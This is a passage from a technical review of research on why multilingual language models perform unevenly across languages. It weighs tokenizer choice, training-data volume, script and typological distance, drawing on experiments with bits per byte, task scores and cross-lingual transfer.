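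Each model trained on about 9.2 billion tokens, which took two to three passes through the same 25-gigabyte mixture. English made up 37% of the mixture and Russian 18%. Tamil made up less than 0.1%, or 17 megabytes.

In all 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The best tokenizer depended on the language, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers were best in at least one.

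Tokenizer choice mattered more in languages with less training text. Meister and colleagues measured how widely each language's bits per byte varied across the 54 tokenizers and compared that variation with the language's share of the training data. The rank correlation was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Bits per sentence gave much the same result.

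This correlation is also across languages, so it could be confounded by other differences between them. Many of the languages with little text also use non-Latin scripts, and script explained more of the variation in sensitivity (17%) than the logarithm of the data share did (8%). Scores in languages with little text also varied more when the researchers retrained the same model, so some of these languages' apparent sensitivity may be noise.

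### Why 99.4% of the variance is misleading

Across all combinations of tokenizer and language, the language accounted for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte. This doesn't show that tokenization explains only the other 0.6% of the gap between languages.

Part of the 99.4% comes from how many bytes each language uses. As the example above shows, Bengali and German can have very different bits per byte even when a model predicts them equally well. That difference does not reflect the model's ability, but it still counts as variance between languages.

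The tokenizers were also fairly similar. Their vocabularies were nearly the same size, and the researchers built most of them from the same mixture of languages. If Tamil needed more tokens than English with all 54 tokenizers, any resulting harm would be attributed to Tamil rather than to the tokenizer. The 0.6% measures only the effect of switching between these particular tokenizers. Neither figure measures how much of an accuracy gap tokenization explains, because bits per byte is not accuracy.

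### Leaving a language out of the tokenizer

Meister and colleagues also compared four tokenizers built from different sets of languages: English only, the six languages with the most data, the top 21, and all 31. The language models all trained on all 31 languages, so leaving a language out of a tokenizer's set affected only how the tokenizer split that language's text.

Predictions were worse in every language when the tokenizer had been built without that language. For English, the comparison used a separate tokenizer built without English web text. The penalty was largest in Chinese, at 0.264 bits per byte, followed by Korean at 0.088. It tended to be larger in languages with less training data, but the correlation of −0.33 was not statistically significant.

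The experiment shows that neglecting a language in the tokenizer is harmful, but not that longer sequences are the reason. A tokenizer built without a language usually splits it into more tokens. Each token then holds less text, so the models also trained on less text in the languages left out. The median language had 82% as much text as it did with a tokenizer that covered it, and the languages that lost the most text tended to have the largest penalties. The tokenizers probably also split the text in worse places.

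When the researchers replaced the six-language tokenizer with the 31-language one, predictions improved in 30 of the 31 languages. The change in English was within the normal variation between training runs.

### Giving low-resource languages more of the vocabulary

If long sequences were the main problem, a tokenizer with more vocabulary entries for low-resource languages should improve performance in those languages. Meister and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of text used to build the tokenizer and found the opposite.

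In each of five pairs of models, one model used a tokenizer built with each language's natural share of the text, and the other used a tokenizer built with equal shares for the 30 languages other than English. In every pair, the model with the equal-share tokenizer did worse on average on the 15 languages with the smallest natural shares, by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte.

They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least training data got the most text in the tokenizer's sample. Tamil got the largest share, and its text took 62% fewer tokens than before, but the model predicted it much worse. Other figures in the paper imply that Tamil's bits per byte rose from about 0.7 to nearly 1.0.

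The table shows how bits per byte changed with the reversed tokenizer, first for models trained on several passes through their data and then for models trained on a larger mixture without repetition.

| Language | Change, repeated data | Change, no repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

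Repetition therefore accounts for about half of the loss in Tamil. A shortage of text doesn't explain the loss. The researchers trained the model with the reversed tokenizer for longer, so it saw about as much text in total as the original, and Tamil's share of that text rose slightly. When they gave it as many Tamil *tokens* as the original model, which meant even more Tamil text, it still did worse by 0.181.

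Token rarity seems to be only part of the explanation. Many of the new Tamil tokens may have been too rare for the model to learn, and such tokens did take more bits to predict, but they accounted for at most 14% of the loss. With the reversed tokenizer, even tokens that were in both vocabularies and about equally common in training took 1.61 times as many bits in Tamil. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the few contexts where the longer Tamil tokens appeared, though their experiments don't isolate this cause.

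This result is the strongest evidence here that shorter sequences don't always help. But 17 megabytes is very little text, and the reversed shares were deliberately extreme, so the same change might not hurt a commercial model trained on gigabytes of Tamil. Purason and colleagues shortened Estonian sequences by 41% and trained on billions of characters of Estonian, and the effect on scores was small.

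Adding tokens for a language that the model never trains on was even worse. Four of the 54 tokenizers were built from a sample of many more languages, most of them absent from the models' training text. With these four, average bits per byte across 183 languages outside the training mixture were 0.20 to 0.42 higher than with matching tokenizers built from the usual 31 languages. A language seems to benefit from its own tokens only when the model has enough text to learn what they mean.

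### Compression and the amount of text seen

Within a language, tokenizers that packed more bytes into each token generally gave better predictions. An increase of one standard deviation in bytes per token was associated with a drop in loss of about 0.007 bits per byte. But with a fixed number of training tokens, more bytes per token also means more training text, which improves a model whatever its tokenizer.

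Meister and colleagues corrected for this with

adjusted bits per byte = measured bits per byte − β × (ln *T* − average of ln *T*)

where *T* is the amount of text in that language the model trained on, in bytes, and β is the change in bits per byte expected when ln *T* rises by 1. They estimated β from models that they had trained further or retrained, where the amount of text changed but the tokenizer did not. This gave four values between −0.0186 and −0.0397.

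If a model is trained on 20% more Tamil text than is typical, its ln *T* is about 0.18 above average, and the extra text should lower its bits per byte by 0.003 to 0.007. That is half to all of the apparent benefit of a one-standard-deviation improvement in compression.

The next table shows the change in bits per byte associated with a one-standard-deviation change in each of three tokenizer measures, before and after the correction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The measure in the last column is how often the tokenizer splits a multi-byte character between tokens.

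| Value of β used | Bytes per token | Fertility | Characters split between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.0071* | +0.0154* | +0.0113* |
| −0.0186 | −0.0070* | +0.0154* | +0.0113* |
| −0.0257 | −0.0055 | +0.0147* | +0.0108* |
| −0.0365 | −0.0029 | +0.0135* | +0.0099* |
| −0.0397 | −0.0031 | +0.0135* | +0.0099* |

The link with compression is no longer significant for three of the four values of β, and it shrinks by more than half for the two largest. Meister and colleagues suggest that earlier studies linking compression to performance may have measured the effect of extra text.

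Fertility (tokens per word) stays significant, which is puzzling because within one language it measures nearly the same thing as compression (bytes per token). Their product is bytes per word, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The difference in results probably comes from combining languages in one regression. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so their fertilities are very high and vary a great deal between tokenizers. These three languages therefore influence the fertility result much more than the compression result. The remaining link with fertility is weak evidence that longer sequences do harm in general.

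Tamil is again an exception. Across the 54 tokenizers, models whose tokenizers split Tamil into *more* tokens tended to predict it better, even before any correction for the amount of text.

The corrected figure is the relevant one when the available text, rather than computing power, limits the developer. This is probably the case for the lowest-resource languages.

### The effect of one vocabulary entry

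*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of representing a string as one token instead of two. The study used the cutoff in byte-pair encoding, which adds tokens to the vocabulary in order until it reaches a size its developers choose. If the limit is 32,000, the last few strings added are about as common as the next few in line, but only the added strings become single tokens.

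The team used a method called regression discontinuity to compare strings in a window of 5,000 around the limit. If tokenization had no effect, the probability a model gives to these strings should change smoothly along the list. A sudden jump at the limit shows the effect of a string having its own token.

In an English model with 57 million weights, strings just inside the vocabulary limit received roughly 17 times the probability they would have had outside it. With 850 million weights, the ratio was about 2.7, and it didn't shrink during training. Lesci and colleagues suggest that longer token sequences could therefore make models less likely to produce text in low-resource languages.

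This is good evidence that splitting a string can lower its probability, but the result can't be extrapolated to a whole language. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1, so the extra probability for one string comes from others, and the effect on a whole text could be much smaller. The experiment also used only English, where the model has plenty of text to learn each new token from. In Tamil, where text was scarce, adding many tokens at once made predictions worse.

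### Task scores in 159 models

Better predictions don't guarantee better answers, so researchers have also tested whether tokenizers affect task scores. An early study, *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training: Negligible or Crucial?* (Ali and colleagues, 2024), varied the tokenization algorithm and vocabulary size in otherwise comparable models. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the controlled studies that generally did not support a link between compression and performance.

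Lopardo and colleagues tested the link on a much larger scale. They combined the 14 TokSuite models with 45 English models from an earlier project and 100 small models of their own, each trained on English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic or Vietnamese alone. They scored these 159 models, which covered nine languages, on 48 benchmarks and compared the scores with 29 measures of the tokenizers.

None of the measures reliably predicted scores. The best predictor was the number of tokens in the vocabulary that begin with a space. Its correlation with scores was 0.27, explaining about 7% of the variation. Fertility, defined here as tokens per byte, had a correlation of 0.07, so models with longer sequences did very slightly better. This correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers removed tasks on which most models scored close to chance. No pair of measures explained more than 9% of the variation.

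The overall correlations may be too low. The team put scores on a common scale within each language and task, but apparently didn't do the same for the tokenizer measures. Thai and English differ in tokens per byte whatever the tokenizer, so combining languages would partly hide any relationship within each one. This can't explain the whole result, because even within a single language and group of models, the same measure could go with higher scores on one task and lower scores on another.

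The choice of tokenizer affected scores. Among the TokSuite models, the best and worst averages differed by 3.4 points in Turkish, about 4 in Chinese, Farsi and Italian, and 8.0 in English. On a test of analogies, the difference reached 46 points. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for models with four of the tokenizers, along with the lowest and highest averages among all 14 models.

| Language | Guessing | ByT5 (bytes) | GPT‑2 | GPT‑4o | Gemma 2 | Lowest | Highest |
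|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| Chinese | 33.8 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| Turkish | 34.0 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 47.8 |
| Farsi | 23.1 | 31.1 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| Italian | 35.0 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

The model with the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model, scores lowest in every language. Without that model, the ranges fall to between 2.1 and 4.0 points, so one unusual tokenizer accounts for much of the spread.

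The byte-level model is the most useful for judging the effect of length. Its sequences were on average nearly five times as long as those of the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, and it was trained on only about a fifth as much text. It also had fewer weights in total, because a vocabulary of 259 tokens needs far fewer embeddings than one of 256,000. Despite these disadvantages, it came within a point of the Gemma 2 tokenizer model in Chinese, Turkish and Farsi, and within three in English and Italian.

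GPT‑2's tokenizer gives a similar result. Its developers built it almost entirely from English text, so it splits Farsi into many more tokens than GPT‑4o's does. But the model trained with it had the fourth-highest Farsi average of the 14, ahead of the model with GPT‑4o's tokenizer. The Farsi scores are too close to chance for the exact ranking to mean much, though a large penalty for long sequences should still have been visible.

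Long sequences can even have an advantage. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the byte-level model held up better than most when questions contained typing errors and other natural variations. A misspelling can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, but it changes only a few bytes of a byte-level model's input.

Lopardo and colleagues ran one of the few such tests in Amharic. For each language, they trained small models with 130 million weights on the same text, with vocabularies ranging from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens. Larger vocabularies shorten sequences, but the average Amharic score with byte-pair encoding was 35.8% with the smallest vocabulary and 34.9% with the largest, with no clear trend in between. The models scored little better than chance on everything except a grammar test, so these results rule out only a large effect on simple tasks.

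In models with 350 million weights, enlarging the vocabulary from 8,192 to 98,304 tokens raised the average score from 39.6% to 41.7% in English and from 37.6% to 39.5% in Urdu, but lowered it from 30.2% to 29.5% in Thai. The larger vocabulary also increased the embedding weights from 17 million to 201 million, and the added weights may have helped more than the shorter sequences did.

### How tokenizers can matter when length predicts little

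Changing a tokenizer changes the number of tokens, but it also changes where words are split, how many embeddings the model must learn and how often each token appears in training.

In the 54-tokenizer experiment, splitting characters between tokens explained 21% of the variation within languages in a simple regression, compared with 6% for compression, and it remained significant after correcting for the amount of text. This fits the idea that poorly placed token boundaries do more harm than longer sequences, but finer tokenizers also tend to split more characters, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

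Shorter sequences can also hurt performance, because they require longer tokens, which each occur less often and give the model fewer chances to learn them. This hardly matters with plenty of text, but with 17 megabytes it can outweigh the benefits of shorter sequences. The best sequence length would then depend on how much text a language has, and a single correlation between length and performance would mix cases where shorter sequences help with cases where they hurt.

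Meister and colleagues predicted with 89% accuracy which of two tokenizers would give lower average bits per byte. This does not necessarily contradict the failure of all 29 measures in the 159 models, because the prediction combined 278 separate measurements, nine kinds for each language. It also applied only to models trained in one way, with the benefits of seeing more text included. Such a method can be a good guide to one training run without identifying a property that makes tokenizers good everywhere.

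The effects on task scores were also small. In the same experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in fertility was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points on a grammar test and 0.4 on natural language inference, without correcting for the amount of text. Large models often score more than 20 points lower in languages such as Wolof and Yoruba than in English. But a model that scores near chance has few points to lose, so the small drops in this experiment can't be applied directly to larger models.

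### Small models and short texts

Nearly all the evidence from this design comes from models with 57 million to about two billion weights. On Belebele, a reading test with four options, the models Meister and colleagues tested averaged 23% to 27%, no better than guessing. On natural language inference, where guessing gives 33%, the best result in Arabic was 35.5%. Lower bits per byte went with higher average scores on commonsense questions and inference, but bits per byte was unrelated to scores on general-knowledge questions. A single vocabulary entry has a smaller effect in larger models, which suggests that awkward tokens may also harm them less.

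None of these studies compared how much demonstrations helped under different tokenizers. The bits-per-byte tests used single sentences, each far shorter than the models' context window of 2,048 tokens, and the small models trained by Lopardo and colleagues could take only 1,024 tokens. Six worked maths problems in Telugu would nearly fill that 1,024-token window even with GPT‑4o's tokenizer. The experiments therefore test whether long sequences make a language harder to learn, but they provide little evidence on whether long sequences make a long few-shot prompt harder to use.

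## Experiments on training data volume and language distance

To test the two rival explanations, scarce training data and distance between languages, researchers have to vary how much text a model trains on or which languages it learns together. Experiments that change only the tokenizer don't test either explanation.

### More text or a better tokenizer

*How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) was an early study comparing the effects of data and tokenization. It examined why mBERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, often did worse than similar models built for a single language. The single-language models had usually seen more text in their language, and their tokenizers often split it into fewer tokens, so either difference could have explained their better results.

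The researchers therefore trained new models on Wikipedia text in Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. For each language, one model used a single-language tokenizer and another used mBERT's. They also retrained mBERT's embeddings with each tokenizer. After fine-tuning on five kinds of task, the models with the single-language tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons.

The older single-language models had trained on more text than the new ones, from about twice as much to more than 40 times as much. They beat the new models with single-language tokenizers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions were in Indonesian, where the older model ignored capital letters. The table shows the average gains, in points, for the languages other than Indonesian.

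| Task | Gain from the single-language tokenizer, same text | Gain from more text, same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Sentiment | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Finding names | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Sentence structure | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Parts of speech | 0.0 | +0.6 |

A suitable tokenizer and a great deal more training text helped about equally with questions about a passage and with sentiment, but the extra text helped much more with sentence structure. The tokenizer column probably also includes some effect of data. Both models in each pair trained for the same number of steps on sequences of a fixed token length, so the model with fewer tokens per word made more passes over the same Wikipedia text.

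### Languages with long words

Agglutinative languages build long words from many parts. In Turkish, *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). In fusional languages, one ending marks several grammatical features. For example, the "s" in "walks" marks the present tense, the third person and the singular.

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) investigated why models tend to predict agglutinative languages less well. They first confirmed the gap in 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Models of the same size and data level were trained on the same number of tokens, so a shortage of tokens did not cause the gap. They then tested three explanations.

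One explanation was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in worse places. The researchers checked how often a tokenizer split words between the stem and the ending in 22 languages. It did so in 66.3% of the agglutinative words it split and 53.3% of the fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Another possible explanation was that agglutinative languages need more tokens. Their sequences were only 3.5% longer on average for the same translated text, and sequence length did not correlate with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token (lower is better). How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for the type of language.

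The remaining explanation was that equal budgets gave agglutinative languages less content. Arnett and Bergen tested this on a second set of models, Goldfish, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English got 30 megabytes of text where English got 10. The gap between the two types was no longer statistically significant in these models, and Arnett and Bergen conclude that differences in dataset size can account for it.

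A gap remained, however, with perplexity averaging 143.6 in agglutinative languages and 132.6 in fusional ones. The paper gives a p-value of 0.077, but its t-statistic of 1.18 would imply about 0.24, so one of the two is presumably a misprint. The difference in data volume also seems too small to explain the gap. If agglutinative text takes 3.5% more tokens, as the paper's figures indicate, an equal token budget holds only about 3% less content, which should hardly affect a model. The Goldfish models also had larger vocabularies and tokenizers built from more text, and either change could have narrowed the gap.

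Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, also object to the measurements. Perplexity is an average per token, so it isn't comparable between languages with different tokenizers and test texts. The check on word splits counted only the boundary after the stem, so *araba/ları* was scored as fully correct even though it misses the second boundary. When Poelman and colleagues counted every boundary, neither type of language scored consistently better.

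The 2024 study is good evidence that sequence length didn't cause this particular gap, because the lengths differed so little, but it is weaker evidence that data volume did. Both types of language also had their own tokenizers, so we can learn little from the result about languages like Amharic, whose text takes several times as many tokens as English on a shared tokenizer.

### How a token premium reduces training data

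When the token premium is large, an equal token budget does give a language much less content. The content, measured in the tokens the same text would take in English, is

content = token budget ÷ token premium.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 billion tokens each of English and two other languages, both with a token premium of 3. One has plenty of text on the web, and the other has text equivalent to only 1 billion English tokens. The developer then builds a better tokenizer that halves both premiums to 1.5. Here is the content the model sees in each case, in billions of English tokens.

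| | English | Premium of 3, plenty of text | Premium of 3, little text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 10 | 3.3 | 1, read 3.3 times |
| Better tokenizer | 10 | 6.7 | 1, read 6.7 times |

In the language with plenty of text, the original tokenizer limits the model to one third of the content it trains on in English, and the better tokenizer doubles that amount. Tokenization therefore partly causes low data volume, as well as being associated with it. In the language with little text, the better tokenizer only increases how often the model trains on the same text.

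Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, measured how much of a better tokenizer's benefit comes from the extra text. They trained 39 models, each with about a billion weights, on one or two languages chosen from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The models differed only in their languages, tokenizers and length of training. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 vocabulary entries, but one divided them among 419 languages and another among these five.

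With the five-language tokenizer, models trained on 20% to 48% more text for the same number of tokens. Their predictions improved by 0.021 bits per byte in English and 0.034 in Arabic. When models were compared after training on equal amounts of text, the improvements were still 0.017 and 0.028, even though the model with the five-language tokenizer had trained for fewer steps. The extra text therefore accounted for a little under a fifth of the benefit. The rest came from something else about the tokenizer, such as splitting text in better places.

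Extra text explained a larger share of the apparent benefit of compression in the experiment by Meister and colleagues than in this one. The results may differ because all five languages here have plenty of text to learn new tokens from. Task scores were also higher with the five-language tokenizer. After correction for guessing, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 5.2 points in German and 2.3 points in English, with the other languages in between.

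### Adding text in related languages

If distance between languages matters, a low-resource language should gain more from added text in similar languages than in dissimilar ones.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each model had one target language, with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained some models on that text alone and others with added text in either the ten most similar languages or the ten least similar. They kept each target language's tokenizer the same throughout, so tokenization could not affect the comparison. Then they worked out how much more target-language text would have given the same improvement as the text in other languages.

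For languages with 1 million tokens, adding similar languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the target language. Adding dissimilar languages was equivalent to having 22% more. Language distance therefore made a difference equivalent to about 110,000 tokens, which is small compared with how much the amount of text varies between languages. In the web collection used for AfroBench, Swahili has almost 500 times as much text as Wolof.

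Similarity in grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in how well the models predicted these languages. Adding geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised the figure only to 26.4%. Grammar therefore seems to matter more than shared words, though Chang and colleagues point out that similar grammar may partly reflect common ancestry. They did not measure script separately.

Adding other languages made models worse at languages that already had plenty of text. For target languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target text, even in the largest models, which had 45 million weights. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. The researchers think the models were too small to hold so much information, so the harm should be smaller in larger models.

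### Transfer between pairs of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied transfer with models of 2 billion weights. They compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs ÷ tokens the single-language model needs).

Both counts are the number of tokens a model needs to reach the same quality of prediction in the target language. The single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the two-language model needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, then the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, because the model needed 52.5 billion tokens of the target language instead of 42 billion.

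The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid of languages. After they put the scores on a common scale, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

Longpre and colleagues attribute the script effect mainly to shared tokens. The very high statistical certainty they report for the effect is probably overstated, because the same 38 languages recur throughout the grid. The tokenizer is a bigger concern. It had 64,000 entries for more than 400 languages, so it split text in many non-Latin scripts into small pieces. A billion tokens of English would then carry more content than a billion tokens of Hindi, and poor tokenization could account for some of the apparent effect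 of script.

### Better tokenizers with the same script gap

The 39 models are a direct test of this because the 419-language tokenizer closely copies the one in *ATLAS*. The researchers paired English with each of the other four languages and compared how well each two-language model predicted text with how well a single-language model did after training on the same number of target-language tokens. The table gives the average change in per cent, where a negative number means that adding the second language made predictions worse.

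| Languages the tokenizer covers | Effect of English on the other language | Effect of the other language on English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

The differences between tokenizers are small and, overall, not statistically significant. A better tokenizer improved the single-language and two-language models about equally, so the benefit of learning a second language stayed about the same.

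With all four tokenizers, adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. Poor tokenization therefore can't be the only reason transfer is weaker across scripts. But there are only two same-script pairs and two cross-script pairs, and Arabic and Chinese differ from English in grammar and ancestry as well as script. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their own data which of these differences is responsible, and they rely on *ATLAS* for the role of script. They also trained each configuration only once.

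The tokenizer did change how the models represented the two languages. The team measured how often a sentence's internal state was closer to its translation's than to any other sentence's. For English and German, this share reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. *DEPART*, the regression study, found that this kind of similarity best predicted scores. Here similarity rose without any increase in transfer, which is a reason to doubt that similarity alone helps a model use what it learned in another language.

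Better tokenization did lead the models to share more stored facts between languages. The researchers found the 100 neurons (small processing units) most important to a fact in one language, switched them off, and measured the damage to the same fact in the other language. They divided this by the damage from switching off the other language's own neurons for that fact. The ratio rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language tokenizer for French, and from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic. It hardly changed for Chinese.

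### Two copies of English

Real languages differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference blocks transfer. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed almost all of these differences by training a model on two copies of English. They gave every token in the vocabulary a duplicate with a different number and encoded half the text using only the duplicates. If "dog" is token 5 in one copy, it is token 65,541 in the other. Both copies have the same grammar, sequence length and amount of text, and split words into tokens in the same way, but nothing marks the two tokens as having the same meaning.

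To measure how much knowledge the model shared between the copies, the team invented 2,048 facts, such as that a fictional company sells silver-plated bicycles. They placed documents about each fact in the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, then asked multiple-choice questions. For questions in language A, they fitted

accuracy = α + *b*ₐ × (documents in A) + *b*ᵦ × (documents in B)

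and defined the sharing score as *b*ᵦ ÷ *b*ₐ, in per cent. If 100 English documents raise accuracy in English by 5 points and 100 Arabic documents raise it by 0.05, the score from Arabic to English is 1%. The table gives the average of both directions for models with 360 million weights. Scores slightly below zero are due to noise.

| Languages | Tokens | Sharing score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | none shared | −2.6 |
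| Two copies of English | 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6 |
| Two copies of English | 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7 |
| English and Russian | original scripts | 1.9 |
| English and Russian | Russian words replaced with English ones | 23.3 |
| English and Arabic | original scripts | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3 |
| English and Arabic | Arabic words replaced with English ones | 12.6 |

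Neither the model nor one with 7 billion weights shared knowledge between the two copies of English. Long sequences, scarce data and different grammar were all absent, so having no tokens in common was enough to prevent sharing. Even when matching tokens started training with identical embeddings, the embeddings diverged, and the score was 78.6% rather than 100%.

*ATLAS* and the other transfer studies measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it recalls facts. Gaber's English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, although it shared almost no facts between the two languages. Making a model's internal states for matching passages more similar didn't help much, and the sharing score was 2.5%.

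Replacing the words of a real language with English ones did help. The team used a dictionary to swap each Arabic word for an English word of similar meaning, keeping Arabic word order and grammar. The new version needed about 30% more tokens, so the model trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents, yet it shared far more knowledge and predicted English better. In this experiment, then, the meaning of the tokens mattered much more than their number. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the score fell to 3.0%.

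Even with the dictionary, most of what the model learned in one language did not transfer to the other. Transfer from English to the rewritten Arabic was only 7.3% of full value, compared with 17.9% in the other direction. The remaining shortfall could come from dictionary errors or from real differences between the languages, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of language distance.

These results probably exaggerate the barrier in everyday models. An earlier study, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), describes results from copied languages as an upper bound on transfer between real languages, but only for models whose languages share no tokens. Real languages share digits, names and loanwords. Large commercial models must also share much more than 1% of what they learn across languages. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English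 on a broad exam, which would hardly be possible if it had to learn every fact from Yoruba text.

### Changing the script of a real language

Changing a language's script leaves its grammar and content unchanged, so the effect of script can be tested separately from that of typological distance. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on eight languages, either in their usual scripts or in Latin letters. The same words took up 50 billion tokens in the usual scripts and 33 billion in Latin letters. The table gives their smallest model's scores out of 100 after fine-tuning on intent recognition.

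| Language | Usual script | Latin letters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 79.9 | +4.3 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 77.8 | +5.2 |
| Polish | 71.0 | 77.4 | +6.4 |
| Russian | 73.1 | 77.8 | +4.7 |
| Hindi | 71.1 | 75.7 | +4.6 |
| Urdu | 63.3 | 73.7 | +10.4 |
| Tamil | 65.6 | 69.8 | +4.2 |
| Malayalam | 66.2 | 71.9 | +5.7 |

Urdu gained most, as expected if a common script helps transfer. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are mutually intelligible, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. The researchers report that models trained on text in Latin letters also did best in prompting tests, including few-shot ones.

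Shorter sequences could explain part of these gains, but English gained as much as Tamil even though the conversion left English text unchanged. English may have benefited from the other languages, or from a larger share of the vocabulary once the vocabulary had only one script to cover. The experiment shows that a common script can help when grammar and content stay the same, but not how much tokenization contributes.

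The switch to Latin letters has to happen before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the small model on the usual scripts and introduced Latin letters only in fine-tuning, its average on this task fell from 69.8 to 45.3.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on grammar. For seven languages with non-Latin scripts, retraining on text in Latin letters made a sentence in one language more likely to influence which structures the model preferred in another. Helpful influence grew more than harmful influence did.

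### How much shared tokens matter

Languages with a common script also tend to share tokens, so the effects of script and shared tokens are hard to separate. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) varied only the vocabulary overlap between pairs of languages. Models with shared tokens did better than models with none on inference and on questions about a passage, and transfer generally improved as the overlap grew.

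Other results suggest that shared vocabulary plays a smaller role. In the 252-language study, it added little beyond the effect of similar grammar, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gains from writing text in Latin letters did not follow the amount of overlap. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, no facts transferred between English and Arabic written in Latin letters, even though the two share many tokens.

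The best explanation may be that shared tokens help most when they have similar meanings in both languages. Related languages have many similar words with similar meanings, which can share tokens when written in the same script, while Arabic and English have few. This would explain why Latin letters helped in the eight-language experiment, which included several related pairs, but not in the experiment on English and Arabic. It doesn't explain why any kind of overlap brought the internal representations of two languages closer together, as Kallini and colleagues found.

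### Inherent difficulty or design choices

Shani and colleagues argue in their survey that performance differences between languages "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". Children learn whatever language surrounds them, and the gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise the amount of content, the encoding and how words are split. They therefore attribute the gaps to design choices, including tokenization, how training text is selected, and sharing one set of weights across very different languages.

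The evidence for this is weaker than the survey suggests where it rests on Arnett and Bergen, because the gap they measured became statistically insignificant but was not shown to have disappeared. Competition between languages for a model's weights may also be only a modest problem in larger models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could cover four times as many languages without loss of performance by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then need about 32% less text, because training on one language improves performance in others.

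In the 39-model experiment, Arabic and Chinese still gained less from English than French and German did, so fixing the tokenizer isn't enough to close the gap. But this doesn't contradict the survey's main claim. The survey names mismatched scripts as a barrier to sharing knowledge, and the same language can be written in more than one script. If script causes the remaining gap, developers could reduce it by converting text to a common script before training.

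If grammar causes the weak transfer from English to Arabic, the survey's position would be harder to defend, but weak transfer wouldn't make Arabic harder to learn from Arabic text. To find out whether some languages are inherently harder to learn, researchers would need to train models on the same content in each language and compare them with a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Poelman and colleagues note that parallel texts large enough for this are rare.
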